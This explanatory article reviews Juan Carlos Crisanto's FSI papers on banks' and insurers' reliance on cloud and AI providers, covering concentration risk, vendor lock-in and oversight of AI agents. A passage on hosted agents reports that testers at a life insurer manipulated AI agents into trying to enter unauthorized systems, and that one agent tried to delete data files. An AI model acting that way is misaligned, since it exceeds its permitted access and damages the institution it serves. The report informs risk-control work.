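# Juan Carlos Crisanto on financial institutions' dependence on AI providers

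## Crisanto's work on technology providers, from cloud to AI

Banks and insurers buy much of their computing, and increasingly their artificial intelligence, from a few technology companies. If one of those companies suffers a long outage, many financial institutions could lose the same service at once. In most countries, financial supervisors oversee the institutions but have little involvement with the technology company.

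Juan Carlos Crisanto has co-written papers on financial institutions' dependence on technology providers since 2018, first about cloud computing and later about AI. He is Deputy Chair of the Financial Stability Institute (FSI), part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is based in Basel, Switzerland, and serves the world's central banks. He manages the FSI's daily business. According to *Juan Carlos Crisanto*, a profile from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), he also oversees the FSI's work on technology and innovation and leads its activities on insurance supervision. The BIS's page, *Juan Carlos Crisanto*, lists a law degree from Peru's Pontificia Universidad Católica, a master's degree from the London School of Economics, and a post as head of the Regulation Department at the Peruvian authority for banks, insurers and pension funds. He joined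 the BIS in August 2001. In 2012–13 he worked in the secretariat of the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, and assessed how member countries were implementing its Basel III rules. His papers reflect this background in law and regulation. They mostly discuss what a supervisor can ask for, from whom, and under which power, and include only the engineering detail needed to answer those questions.

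The BIS created the FSI in 1998 to help supervisors worldwide strengthen their financial systems, according to the BIS's *About the FSI*. The institute publishes papers, holds meetings and trains officials. According to the Financial Stability Institute's *2025 in review*, it published 14 papers and ran 34 events that year, and 288 authorities subscribed to its online courses. Its papers are for the people who write the rules, but it makes no rules itself, so nothing Crisanto and his co-authors recommend binds anyone until a legislature or a supervisor adopts it. They also state in each paper that the views are their own and not necessarily those of the BIS.

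Four terms recur throughout this work. A third-party provider is an outside company that supplies a service to a financial institution, such as a firm that calculates credit scores for a bank's loan applicants. A cloud provider is a company that rents out computing power, storage and software over a network. A bank might, for example, rent space on Amazon's machines to store its customers' account records. A foundation model is an AI model that its developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. A bank could connect one to its own policy documents so that branch staff can ask it questions about them. Operational resilience is the ability to keep delivering critical services through a disruption, such as keeping card payments working when one of a bank's data centres floods.

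### The 2018 study of insurers and the cloud

In *Regulating and supervising the clouds*, Crisanto, Donaldson and colleagues (2018) compared how financial authorities deal with insurers that use cloud computing, which nobody had done across countries before. They read the public documents and interviewed officials from 14 authorities: two in the United Kingdom, one at European Union level, and one each in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Hong Kong, India, the Netherlands, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland and the United States.

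Insurers came late to the cloud and started with uses such as email and personnel records. By 2018 some were running their core business on it, including underwriting, claims and actuarial models. How much control an insurer keeps depends on what it rents. If it rents bare infrastructure, it still controls the operating system and the applications. If it rents a platform, it controls only its own applications and some settings, and if it rents finished software, only the settings. An insurer can also depend on a cloud provider it has no contract with, for example when a company that processes its claims automatically runs its AI on that provider's machines.

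Five companies supplied more than 60% of the world's cloud computing services at the end of 2017. Crisanto and colleagues took this figure from a market research firm, and it is the paper's main evidence of concentration risk, which arises when many institutions, or many functions of one institution, depend on few providers. They named Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Google and Alibaba as the main providers of cloud infrastructure in early 2018, with Amazon in the lead. Outages at large technology companies over the previous decade had cut customers off for between eight hours and five days, and some customers had lost recently written data. Crisanto and colleagues also cite an estimate by Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and the risk-modelling company AIR Worldwide that a sustained outage at a major cloud provider would leave 12.4 million American businesses without their IT services and cost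 finance and insurance firms $447 million.

Neither number shows how exposed insurers were. The 60% covers customers of every kind worldwide, and insurers might have been more concentrated than that, or less. The American financial industry as a whole could absorb a loss of $447 million. A systemic threat would require more, such as a failure of critical services at many institutions at once. To find out whether that could happen, a supervisor would need to know which insurers relied on which provider, and for what.

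Most supervisors applied their general rules on outsourcing, where a provider does work the insurer would otherwise do itself, to insurers' use of the cloud. Some added cloud-specific guidance. The rules applied only to material arrangements, which authorities defined differently. In Singapore, for example, any arrangement that exposed customer information to possible theft or loss was material. All 14 authorities held the insurer's board and senior management fully responsible for whatever the insurer outsourced. They also generally expected the contract to give the insurer, its auditors and the supervisor a right of inspection. Those with cloud-specific rules expected a documented plan for leaving the provider without undue disruption.

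Supervisors differed considerably in how much they heard in advance. Eight of the 14 authorities required insurers to notify them of material cloud arrangements, though sometimes only after the fact. The Swiss and Saudi authorities required prior approval. The Australian authority classed cloud use as low, heightened or extreme inherent risk, and encouraged insurers to consult it before entering into arrangements in the upper two categories. The remaining four authorities, in Canada, India, Singapore and the United States, required neither notice nor approval, though three of them wanted detailed reports on outsourcing regularly or on request.

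All of these duties fall on the insurer. Crisanto and colleagues found that most authorities did not supervise the cloud providers directly, even where they had the right to inspect premises and obtain information. The main providers were large international technology firms, which made direct supervision hard. Only one authority mentioned having visited a cloud provider, and that provider was dominant in one line of insurance business.

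Crisanto's later work builds on the finding about concentration. Authorities widely accepted that reliance on a few providers could create systemic risk for insurers, yet very few reviewed that reliance across the industry. One authority had a database that it could use to assess concentration among insurers or even across the whole financial sector. Another identified the "top" providers by the number of contracts they held with insurers, a crude measure because it gives an email system the same weight as a claims system. Better data existed in at least Singapore, where the supervisor already required institutions to keep a register showing whether each arrangement supported critical operations and whether the institution had identified an alternative provider.

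This evidence is limited because the study does not give a number for "very few" or name the authorities, and 14 selected supervisors cannot represent supervisors worldwide. The study also concerns insurers, but it compares the insurance rules with the European Banking Authority's December 2017 recommendations on cloud outsourcing by banks and finds them very similar. Its findings about the rules therefore probably hold for banks as well. The study does not establish whether bank supervisors were any better at monitoring concentration.

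### From the cloud to big techs

Four years later, Crisanto turned from the service to the companies selling it. In *Big tech interdependencies*, Crisanto, Ehrentraud and colleagues (2022) examined big techs, which are large companies whose main business is digital services. They asked how the parts of a big tech group depend on one another, how the group and outside financial institutions depend on each other, and what financial authorities should do about it. They studied Alibaba, Amazon, Grab, Jumia, Mercado Libre and Rakuten. Alibaba and Amazon operate globally across many lines of business. The other four are smaller and more regional, and sell services such as ride-hailing, e-commerce and payments in Southeast Asia, Africa, Latin America and Japan.

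No comprehensive source on the structure of these groups existed, so Crisanto and colleagues pieced one together from securities prospectuses, annual reports, press coverage and other material for investors. They could therefore find only what companies had to disclose or chose to, and they acknowledge that the workings behind the platforms are "largely removed from view". The six groups do not include Microsoft and Google, both among the main cloud providers in the 2018 study, which the authors leave to future research. They warn that trouble at one provider could spread to many institutions, but their company-level evidence on global cloud providers comes from Amazon and Alibaba.

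At a BIS conference on big techs in Basel in February 2023, Crisanto chaired a session on their role as providers of critical services to financial institutions, according to the programme in the BIS's *Big techs in finance* (2023). The panellists were Marlene Amstad, chair of the Swiss supervisor FINMA, Marcel Haag of the European Commission, Duncan Mackinnon of the United Kingdom's Prudential Regulation Authority, and Maria Tsani, who handled financial services policy for Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Their topics, which the 2018 paper had also covered, included how to minimise concentration risk and how to oversee cloud providers that had become important to the whole system.

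### AI and the familiar risks

Crisanto turned to AI in *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, 2024). Many governments had already published principles for AI, and many papers had described them. Crisanto and his colleagues wanted to know what happens when a financial supervisor tries to enforce such principles. They combined desk research with discussions with financial institutions and authorities, and concentrated on newer guidance from Brazil, China, the European Union, Qatar, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

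Their test case is underwriting, the process by which a lender or insurer decides whether to accept an applicant and at what price. It is a good choice because underwriting is core business, mistakes in it cost money and harm customers, and the EU's AI Act treats creditworthiness assessments, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, as high-risk uses of AI. However, most of the AI uses they reviewed still served internal efficiency rather than underwriting, and institutions were especially careful about using generative AI, which produces new text or images, in anything customers would see. Older uses of AI were well established. HSBC, for example, estimated that its AI tool for detecting money laundering found two to four times as much suspicious activity as its previous system, with 60% fewer alerts. They call their survey of uses a point-in-time snapshot, taken in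 late 2024.

Overall, Crisanto and colleagues conclude that AI may make existing risks worse but "currently does not appear to present new ones". They reach this conclusion by placing each harm AI could do in a category that supervisors already use. A bank that feeds a model inaccurate data may underestimate how many borrowers will default, which is credit risk. If nobody can explain how a model reaches its results, nobody can properly check whether its design is sound, which is model risk. An insurer whose model learned only from past data may charge too little after the outbreak of a new disease. Institutions that use similar models and data may all react to events in the same way, a form of herding, which supervisors worried about long before AI.

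This partly reflects how wide the headings are. The IAIS defines operational risk as, roughly, the risk of loss from failing systems, staff, procedures or controls, and it is hard to think of an AI failure that would not fit. The authors also make an exception for generative AI, which they write brings "unique risks" because people treat a model as though it had human qualities and overestimate what it can do. The claim is safest if it means only that supervisors need no new categories to describe what AI does to a bank. It is little help in judging how large the familiar risks might become.

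Most authorities seem to have reasoned that the risks are familiar and that existing rules should cover most of them. In an OECD survey of 49 jurisdictions in early 2024, the majority planned no new rules on AI in finance. Among the authorities that Crisanto and colleagues examined, only Qatar's central bank and several American state insurance regulators had issued regulations specifically on financial institutions' use of AI. Crisanto and colleagues doubt that finance needs a separate, comprehensive AI rulebook, partly because a changing technology is hard to define in law.

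They nevertheless pick out six areas where authorities may have to clarify, revise or add rules. Four concern how an institution manages itself: who is responsible for an AI system at each stage of its life, whether staff and board have the skills to manage it, how the institution checks its models, and how it handles data. (Skills became the subject of Crisanto's next paper on technology, written with Johannes Ehrentraud, Jermy Prenio and Jeffery Yong and published in November 2025. According to the Financial Stability Institute's summary, the paper uses a survey to set out how authorities can train their own staff to keep up with technology.) The fifth covers new kinds of lenders and insurers, and arrangements in which several companies jointly serve one customer.

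The sixth is third-party providers. Supervisors have known since at least the cloud study that institutions depend on a few outside companies, but they mostly lacked authority over those companies because financial regulation covers only regulated institutions. A bank can hire better staff or test its models more thoroughly when its supervisor tells it to, but it cannot on its own make a technology company more reliable or reduce the number of other banks that use the same company. AI adds to this dependence because the large AI providers (third parties that supply AI models, their outputs, or data processing done with them) are also the major cloud providers, and the use of purchased AI appeared to be widespread and growing. Crisanto and colleagues think this strengthens the case for giving authorities direct powers over the providers.

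## Why a bank or insurer may not control the AI it buys

A bank can test one laptop before it orders a thousand, and it can switch brands if the maker lets it down. Some AI services are harder to test and replace. An institution depends on an AI provider only when the service matters to its business, it cannot fully inspect what it has bought, and it would struggle to replace it. A tool that summarises meetings may be completely opaque, but the bank does not depend on its provider because staff can go back to taking notes.

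Crisanto and colleagues list loss of control over processes as an operational risk of buying AI, and warn that vendor lock-in can make it worse. A customer is locked in when it cannot change provider without high cost or long delay. With AI, much of the cost comes from redoing work the customer did itself. Suppose a lender has spent a year adapting a provider's model to its own loan files, testing it and training staff to interpret the results. If it changes provider, it can reuse the loan files but has to repeat the testing, because a different model will respond differently to the same file.

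### What institutions buy, and how much

The 2024 paper describes three kinds of purchased AI service. An AI provider may supply a model for the institution to adapt. It may process the institution's data with AI and return the results for use in the institution's own models, as when a lender sends off scanned company accounts and gets back a table of cash flows. Or it may sell only a model's output, such as a credit score, for the institution to use as an input. A bank that buys a score may not know what data went into it, while a bank that adapts a model at least knows what it added.

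Institutions also acquire AI without intending to. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates national financial authorities and international standard-setters. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) includes case studies of large banks that now have a separate category for AI embedded in a wider product. These banks read their suppliers' release notes to catch new AI features that nobody at the bank has approved.

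Crisanto and colleagues found no authoritative data in 2024 on how much AI financial institutions buy, so they drew on surveys. In a 2023 survey of 1,240 respondents in 87 jurisdictions, 78% used third-party AI models and 53% used only those. It covered businesses of all kinds, so the shares among banks and insurers could be much higher or lower. In another survey, most financial institutions expected their use of third-party models to grow by 10–25% over the following year. The figure closest to underwriting comes from a 2020 survey of small and mid-sized American institutions, 20% of which had no in-house staff for credit modelling and left the work to a third party, though those credit models may not have used AI.

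More recent evidence points the same way. The FSB wrote in June 2026 that AI adoption in finance appears to have accelerated since 2024, and that smaller institutions in some jurisdictions are working with AI providers to develop credit-scoring tools. A supervisor would want to know how many lending and insurance decisions rely on a model that the institution did not build, but none of these sources gives that number.

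### The board answers for what it buys

Supervisors already held the board and senior management answerable for work outsourced to the cloud, and Crisanto and colleagues write that the same rule applies to AI. A bank is still answerable to its supervisor for a bad lending model that someone else made.

A bank or insurer needs a proper process for selecting third-party models and must validate them to the same standard as models it builds itself. Its contract should require the provider to supply evidence that the model suits the intended use, test results showing that it works, and an explanation of its assumptions and limitations. Supervisors typically also expect the provider to keep monitoring the model and to modify it when necessary. In some jurisdictions the contract also gives the supervisor a right to audit the provider. For several of these expectations, Crisanto and colleagues cite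 guidance that American bank regulators issued in 2011, long before foundation models were sold commercially.

Trade secrets weaken these checks. A provider may refuse to show its code and other details to protect its intellectual property, and Crisanto and colleagues accept that forcing disclosure could discourage innovation. Regulators therefore allow institutions to validate such models by relying more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking.

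In sensitivity analysis, the bank changes an input and checks how the output changes. If it raises an applicant's income by $5,000 and changes nothing else, the model should not rate the applicant a worse risk. In benchmarking, the bank compares the model's results with those of another model or another reference. Both methods can uncover serious faults without anyone examining the model's internal workings. The bank can also track whether its own borrowers repay, and Crisanto and colleagues think such monitoring could be enough to judge whether a model is reliable.

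A bank needs information from the provider to answer some questions about a model. Testing can't show whether the provider had the right to use the personal data it trained on. Comparing two models trained on similar data may not reveal a fault, because both may have it. Test results also apply only to the version the bank tested, and the FSB warns that providers may change the model behind a service without adequate notice.

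Generative models are also harder to test because the same input can produce different outputs. Suppose a bank submits one application ten times and gets scores that range over eight points, while the extra $5,000 of income moves the average score by three. A single before-and-after comparison would not reliably show the effect of the extra income. The bank would have to run each test many times, and do so again after every update it knew about.

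### A refused loan

Suppose a bank adapts a provider's foundation model to score personal loan applications and refuses a self-employed decorator. The provider chose the original training data, trained the model and decides when to update it. The bank chose the past loans it used to adapt the model, the information the decorator had to submit and the score below which it refuses applicants. It also decided whether a loan officer would check the result before the refusal letter went out.

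Technology firms that sell AI services propose dividing responsibility along the same line, so that each party answers for what it can control. The idea comes from cloud computing. In the decorator's case, the provider would have to document how it developed the foundation model, and the supervisor would hold the bank responsible for adapting and using it soundly. The idea has made some progress since 2024. In the United Kingdom, the Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group, a forum of public bodies and private firms, has published a shared responsibility model for AI. The FSB cites it as an example of a transparency tool made for finance.

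Consumer protection rules generally require a lender to give an applicant like the decorator the main reasons for a refusal. Crisanto and colleagues doubt that the division of labour is enough for the bank to do this. If the score depends more on the foundation model than on the bank's adaptation of it, they write, it is not clear that the bank could adequately explain the decision.

The bank could use a technique such as Shapley values, which estimate how much each input contributed to a particular score. In a survey by the European Banking Authority, 40% of respondents used them. The bank might learn that irregular income lowered the decorator's score the most, and could say so in a letter. But it would not know whether the model had learned that people with irregular incomes default more often, or had picked up an association in its original training that has nothing to do with repaying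 loans. The technique may also mislead the bank. Crisanto and colleagues cite tests on credit underwriting models in which some explanation techniques missed important aspects of how the models behaved.

The comparison with cloud computing is less helpful here than it first appears. When a rented server goes down, engineers can usually work out which layer failed and therefore who was responsible. But the decorator's score is a single number that depends on both the provider's training and the bank's adaptation, and good documentation from both firms would not separate the two effects.

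Still, the problem arises only where the foundation model itself produces the score, or something close to it. The FSB found banks cautious about using AI for core financial decisions. One regional bank in its case studies uses generative AI to extract figures from small businesses' documents and to draft credit proposals for its approvers. Preparing a preliminary proposal now takes 15 minutes instead of more than a day. A bank that works this way can explain a refusal by pointing to the figures and to the approver's reasons. (It should check the figures first, since the system's accuracy in extracting them was only "over 80%".)

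One could instead require the provider to tell customers how its part of the system affected the decision. Crisanto and colleagues point out that financial authorities would then have to identify the providers and oversee them, which most cannot yet do. They also expect customers to blame the bank when something goes wrong, whether the bank built the model or bought it.

### What the Basel Committee and the FSB ask for

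In December 2025 the Basel Committee set out banks' duties in more detail, issuing 12 principles on third-party risk for large internationally active banks and their supervisors. According to the FSI's summary of the principles, *Sound management of third-party risk* (2026), the board should approve a strategy and set the bank's tolerance for disruption. The bank should assess the risks before and throughout an arrangement. It should investigate the provider, sign a binding written contract, monitor performance and prepare to keep operating if the service fails. It should also plan for both an orderly and a sudden end to the arrangement. Three of the principles are for supervisors, who should among other things watch for many banks relying on the same provider.

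These principles apply to a payroll company as much as to an AI provider. They are useful for AI mainly because they also cover the provider's own suppliers. A small company that sells a bank a credit model may have built it on another company's foundation model and may run it on a third company's cloud, but the bank has a contract only with the small company.

The FSB's 12 practices deal specifically with AI. The FSB published a draft on 10 June 2026, took comments until 22 July and issued the final version on 15 October (Turner, 2026, *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services*). The practices are voluntary, and institutions can adapt them to their size and to the risk of each use. According to Turner, the revisions added material on documentation, transparency, third-party risks and agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement.

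The practice on third parties in the FSB's June draft includes familiar contract terms, such as rights to information, access and audit. If a provider is secretive, the FSB suggests that an institution can ask for a model card, in which the developer describes a model's data, uses, limitations and known errors. The institution can also look for an independent certificate of how the provider manages AI. The FSB concedes that these tools are generally not tailored to finance, so a model card may describe how a developer built a model without explaining how a bank can safely connect the model to its own systems.

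An institution that still cannot get enough information should add its own controls, such as more testing before launch, closer human supervision, or using the AI only where little is at stake. It can also ask the provider for warranties and indemnities, though these would only pay for damage after it happens. If no combination of controls reduces the risk to an acceptable level for the institution, the FSB says the institution may decide not to use the product. This is probably the most important advice in the practice, because declining to buy is the only decision entirely up to the institution.

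The FSB's advice on exit is harder to follow. For important uses, it wants an exit strategy that may include another provider or a return to manual work. One large insurer in its case studies receives about 4,000 requests a month for preliminary underwriting assessments. AI now drafts each assessment in about 45 seconds, while staff used to take one to three days. Once a company has reorganised around that speed and its staff have lost practice at the old method, returning to manual work may no longer be practical. Turner lists workforce deskilling among the risks the FSB identified in the final report.

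In its *Response to Consultation*, the Cyber Risk Institute, an American body that develops risk-management frameworks for financial firms, supported most of the draft. Its main objection was to the practice on explainability. It argued that advanced models are opaque by nature, so institutions may be unable to show exactly how a model reached a decision, and that the FSB should emphasise testing, monitoring and documentation. That is a reasonable way to judge whether a model works across thousands of applications, and it resembles what Crisanto and colleagues say about reliability, but it does not give the decorator a reason for the decision. The practice seems to have changed little, since according to Turner's summary the final version still favours explainable models where appropriate and calls for additional controls where transparency is limited.

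### Agents that the provider runs

An AI agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and make a mistake in any of them. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) therefore accepts that people cannot watch every step in real time. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the FSB's draft instead has people set the limits within which an agent may act, and other AI systems alert them when it exceeds those limits. The institution remains accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring.

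Human review is easiest to apply when the institution built the AI agent itself. One large bank in the Financial Stability Board's case studies developed its own fraud-detection agent in three months. The agent proposes new detection rules, and the bank's analysts review every rule before it takes effect.

Suppose an insurer buys an agent that settles small claims, and the provider hosts it, writes its instructions and updates it. The insurer still controls access to its own systems. It can cap each payment, require a second approval above the cap, keep the agent away from other accounts and log everything the agent does in those systems. The FSB recommends such controls for agents that handle money, and the insurer can use them even if the provider won't explain its model. They limit the damage the agent can do, which makes the accountability rule workable for large losses.

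Payment caps and logs do less to prevent bad decisions within the limits. If an update makes the agent slightly harsher towards one kind of claimant, every payment may stay below the cap and every log entry may look normal. The FSB suggests treating agents as "synthetic employees" and adapting personnel controls to them, but an employer normally knows when one employee has replaced another, while an insurer may not know that its agent has been updated. The insurer would need a contract that guarantees notice of each update and enough time to test the new version before it handles real claims.

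Turner describes a life insurer that found during testing that people could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents weren't authorized to use. One agent tried to delete data files. An insurer that buys a hosted agent can run such tests only as far as the provider allows. The Cyber Risk Institute asked the FSB to consider who is responsible when an agent acts outside its intended scope. Under the existing rule, the insurer answers to its supervisor, and whether it can recover its losses from the provider depends on their contract.

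## How shared AI providers can threaten financial stability

A bank can manage its AI provider well and still add to the risk of financial instability if other banks use the same provider. The bank cannot see this from its own contract, because the risk depends on how many institutions rely on the provider and what they rely on it for.

### Market share, critical services and herding

The threat a provider poses to financial stability depends on how much financial institutions rely on it, not just on its market share. If one small firm runs the claims systems of most insurers in a country, an outage at that firm would stop claims payments at those insurers. An outage at a much larger company that rents its computers mostly to retailers and film studios could affect millions of people without disrupting any bank.

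An outage can become systemic only if many institutions rely on the provider for critical services. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) defines a critical service as one whose failure could significantly impair an institution's viability, critical operations or ability to meet key legal and regulatory obligations. A bank's payment software would usually meet that definition.

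Herding is a separate risk, in which institutions with similar models all react in the same way. It can happen even when every system is working. For example, if ten banks run copies of one model on their own computers, bad news about restaurants could lead all ten to cut lending to them in the same week, leaving restaurants unable to borrow.

In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board gave several reasons why institutions might end up with similar models. They may copy one another's choices, or find that only a few models are good enough. They may also share training data without knowing it, because providers do not always disclose their sources. In financial markets, similar models could lead many firms to sell at once. Switching off automated trading as a precaution could also backfire if firms all did it at the same moment. But AI could also make markets more diverse if it helps investors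 build their own strategies.

Crisanto and colleagues list concentration and herding as separate risks in their 2024 paper. Concentration can contribute to herding, since a market with few providers offers few models to choose from, but the two need different remedies. A second data centre can keep a model running through an outage, but it doesn't help when ten banks are all getting the same wrong answer.

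### Safer banks in a more fragile system

The concern about shared providers is that one failure or cyberattack can hit many financial institutions at once because they use the same few companies. The large AI providers also run the clouds that their models depend on, and institutions have no ready substitute for either service. Crisanto and colleagues made most of this argument about the cloud in 2022, and the 2024 paper added the link to AI.

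Crisanto and colleagues also concede in their 2022 paper that relying on big techs might make an individual institution more resilient. Between 2016 and 2021, five big techs spent 3 to 4.5 times as much on technology research and development as five of the world's largest banks. Much of that money presumably went into new products, but Amazon plausibly runs a data centre better than a mid-sized bank does. Crisanto and colleagues still expect this dependence to make disruption worse for the system as a whole.

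In an invented example, ten banks each run their own systems, and each system has a serious outage in 5% of years, independently of the others. The banks then all move to one provider, which has a serious outage in only 1% of years, but each outage shuts down all ten banks' systems at once.

| In a given year | Ten separate systems | One shared provider |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of bank outages | 0.5 | 0.1 |
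| Chance that at least one bank has an outage | 40% | 1% |
| Chance that at least three do | 1.2% | 1% |
| Chance that at least five do | about 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that all ten do | about 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 100 |

Each bank is better off, having cut its own risk by four-fifths. Whether the system is safer depends on how many outages it can absorb. If losing three banks would be a crisis, separate systems and a shared provider are about equally risky. If the system can cope with losing four banks but not five, the shared provider is far more dangerous. The table also understates the shared provider's risk because it counts outages in the same year. Separate systems would rarely fail on the same day, while banks that share a provider would lose service together.

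The figure of 1 in 10 trillion assumes that the banks' own systems are fully independent, but real systems are not. Ten banks may run the same operating system or security software. If a common flaw took all ten down once in a thousand years, the chance of a joint failure in any given year would be about 1 in 1,000, which is still a tenth of the chance with the shared provider.

The example also assumes that no bank has a backup. If each had one that worked half the time, independently of the others, the chance of losing all ten would drop from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100,000. Good backups could preserve most of the benefit of sharing a provider, as long as the banks do not all choose the same backup.

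### How many institutions use the same providers

In the 2022 paper, Crisanto and colleagues give the combined world market share of the four largest cloud providers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Alibaba) as around 70% in one passage and close to two thirds in another. The 2024 paper cites a Stanford University count in which Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft owned 97 of the 163 AI foundation models released from 2019 to 2023.

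These figures are out of date, and they were never good measures of exposure in finance. A count of models treats a model nobody uses the same as one with millions of users. The cloud figure, like the one in the 2018 study, covers customers in every industry. According to an estimate in the 2022 paper, finance made up only about 16% of the market, so the remaining providers, which held about 30%, could in principle have served every financial institution in the world.

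The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed financial firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The top three cloud providers accounted for 73% of all the cloud providers that firms named. The equivalent share was 44% for model providers and 33% for data providers. The share for model providers was 18% in 2022, according to the Financial Stability Board.

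The two authorities published their next survey, with responses from 196 firms, on 26 October 2026. The three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Third parties supplied 39% of reported AI systems, up from 33% in 2024. The authorities warn that changes in the respondents and in the survey's scope limit comparisons between years, so the rise from 73% to 79% may not mean much. The three providers' share still matters because it describes financial firms and has stayed high.

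International figures are similar. In the Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 76% of industry respondents used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's. These shares total 168%, so many institutions use more than one provider. The top three cloud providers served more than 80% of the industry.

The claim that institutions share a few providers is therefore well supported for the cloud. It is weaker for AI models, where institutions spread their business across more providers, although an OpenAI outage could still affect most of the firms in the Cambridge survey in some way. These figures do not show how serious the effect would be, because they do not separate critical services from minor ones.

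### The clouds under the models

Crisanto and colleagues linked AI providers to cloud providers, which fits Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two are among the three most-used model providers in the Cambridge survey, but they started as AI companies and are not major cloud providers.

The argument still applies in a slightly different form, because independent AI companies need other companies' computers. The Financial Stability Board observed in 2024 that the largest technology firms had invested heavily in leading AI start-ups and supplied them with infrastructure, which tied the two groups closely together. A bank that buys its model from one company and its cloud service from another may therefore lose both when a single data centre fails.

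Crisanto and colleagues describe how OakNorth, a British bank, depended on Amazon's cloud through another supplier. OakNorth was a customer of Mambu, a German company that sells banking software, and Mambu kept its code on Amazon's cloud. Jumia, Mercado Libre and Rakuten, regional big techs in the 2022 paper, passed on the same risk because they sold or distributed financial services while storing and processing data on Amazon's cloud.

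The Financial Stability Board divides the supply chain for generative AI into five layers: computing chips, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models and the applications people use. It found that chips are the most concentrated layer. A chip shortage would cause harm more slowly than an outage, because machines already in place would keep running. The more immediate concern is that the same large companies operate in several layers and are linking them. They sell models tuned to their own clouds, which can be fast and cheap, but they may also set prices or conditions that discourage customers from using other companies' technology.

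Banks were already moving payments, records and underwriting to the cloud before they bought generative AI. If the AI runs on the same cloud, a single failure can disable both an automated service and the systems that staff would need to do the job by hand.

### Replacing a provider during an outage

Vendor lock-in matters most in an outage, when time is short. A bank that could move to another provider in six months can use that option to negotiate its next contract, but not to restore service within hours.

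CPMI and IOSCO set international standards for financial market infrastructures (FMIs), which operate payment systems, securities depositories and clearing houses. About two-thirds of the FMIs surveyed for their discussion paper *FMIs’ reliance on third-party service providers* (September 2026) used exit planning to keep open the possibility of replacing a provider. But moving between providers with different technical designs can require an FMI to rebuild its own systems, and the paper concludes that leaving during an outage may not be realistic.

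The providers agreed, telling CPMI-IOSCO that their exit planning with these customers usually covers the loss of one service or one region, and that a customer is unlikely to switch everything off during an incident. In practice, the substitute for a failed data centre is often another data centre belonging to the same company. This protects well against a flood, but less well against a faulty update or an attack that reaches all of the provider's regions.

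How well a bank can cope with losing an AI model depends on the task. If a model that drafts credit proposals goes down, loan officers can write the proposals themselves for a few days, though customers will wait longer. But staff could not check every card payment by hand if a fraud-detection model stopped, so the bank would have to use simpler rules, let more fraud through or block payments.

Supervisors know little about which of these cases is more common. A Financial Stability Board survey of its members in early 2025 found little evidence that authorities were assessing in depth how easily institutions could replace AI services. The Board suggests that authorities collect estimates of how much switching would cost and how long it would take. Even good estimates for single institutions could mislead, because a rival provider that could take on one new customer may not have the capacity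 to take on fifty at once.

### How one failure reaches many institutions

Crisanto and colleagues argue that reliance on a few technology companies is creating "single points of failure". They cite two large outages in 2021, at Facebook and at Amazon Web Services, as evidence that the danger is not just theoretical, but they do not estimate what either outage cost financial institutions. Facebook is not a major cloud provider to banks, so its outage mainly shows that even a very large, well-funded technology company can go down. The Amazon outage is more relevant, but measuring systemic harm would require knowing which critical financial services stopped, at how many institutions and for how long.

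The trade body UK Finance, summarising a Bank of England report in 2026, points out that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt many firms at once. If a provider discovers intruders in its systems, shutting those systems down may be the responsible thing to do, but every bank that uses them would lose the service.

An outage can also affect institutions that aren't customers of the provider. A small bank may keep all its records on its own machines but still send its customers' money through a national payment system. If that system's operator relies on a cloud that fails, the bank's payments stop too. This is why CPMI-IOSCO regard concentration as a particular concern for the operators of such systems, which usually have few alternatives themselves.

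Around three quarters of the operators in their survey rated the risk from having few providers in a market as high or medium, and a similar proportion said the same about depending on one provider for several services. The survey was small, sent out before a discussion with 12 operators in May 2025, and it collected opinions rather than records of incidents. More troublingly, about a third of the operators could see only their direct providers, and few could see beyond those providers' own suppliers. An operator with such limited visibility could use two providers for safety without discovering that both relied on the same third company.

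### How much of finance depends on AI

AI may not add much to the cloud risks described above. The AI uses in the 2024 paper were mostly internal, and the financial system would survive if every bank's writing assistant failed at once. The Financial Stability Board similarly expected herding to be minimal if institutions used language models mainly for drafting, training and finding information.

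The 2026 British survey gives the sceptic some support. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that firms rated only about 7% of their AI systems as highly material, down from 16% in 2024. DIGIT reports that no more than 9% of respondents used AI agents, or planned to in the coming year, for sensitive activities such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers.

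But the share fell because firms reported many more AI systems of every kind. The number of highly material systems went up, and third parties supplied 53% of them, compared with 35% two years earlier. The number of highly material systems from third parties therefore rose by more than half, although different firms answered the two surveys. For a supervisor worried about outages, that number matters more than the share that fell, because adding harmless chatbots lowers the share without making a bank less dependent on the provider of its fraud model.

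Internal uses can matter too. Operations and IT, a category that can include tools that help write software, accounted for about 31% of reported systems, up from around 22% in 2024. A subtle fault in the code such a tool writes could do more harm than a day without the tool, which would only slow programmers down, because the fault could end up in the payment or claims systems of every institution that uses it. The Financial Stability Board warned in 2024 that operational vulnerabilities could grow if institutions came to rely on the same few code-generation tools.

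Firms expect to become more exposed. Wraight reports that 40% rated dependence on critical third parties as a high or severe concern at present, and 63% did so for the next one to three years. The Bank of England wrote in 2026 that a group of public and private bodies it had helped set up was studying concentration among model providers and the spread of AI into credit assessment and trading. So the sceptic's objection was strong in 2024 and still holds for most individual AI systems, but it no longer applies to all the systems that firms consider important.

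### Several models on one cloud

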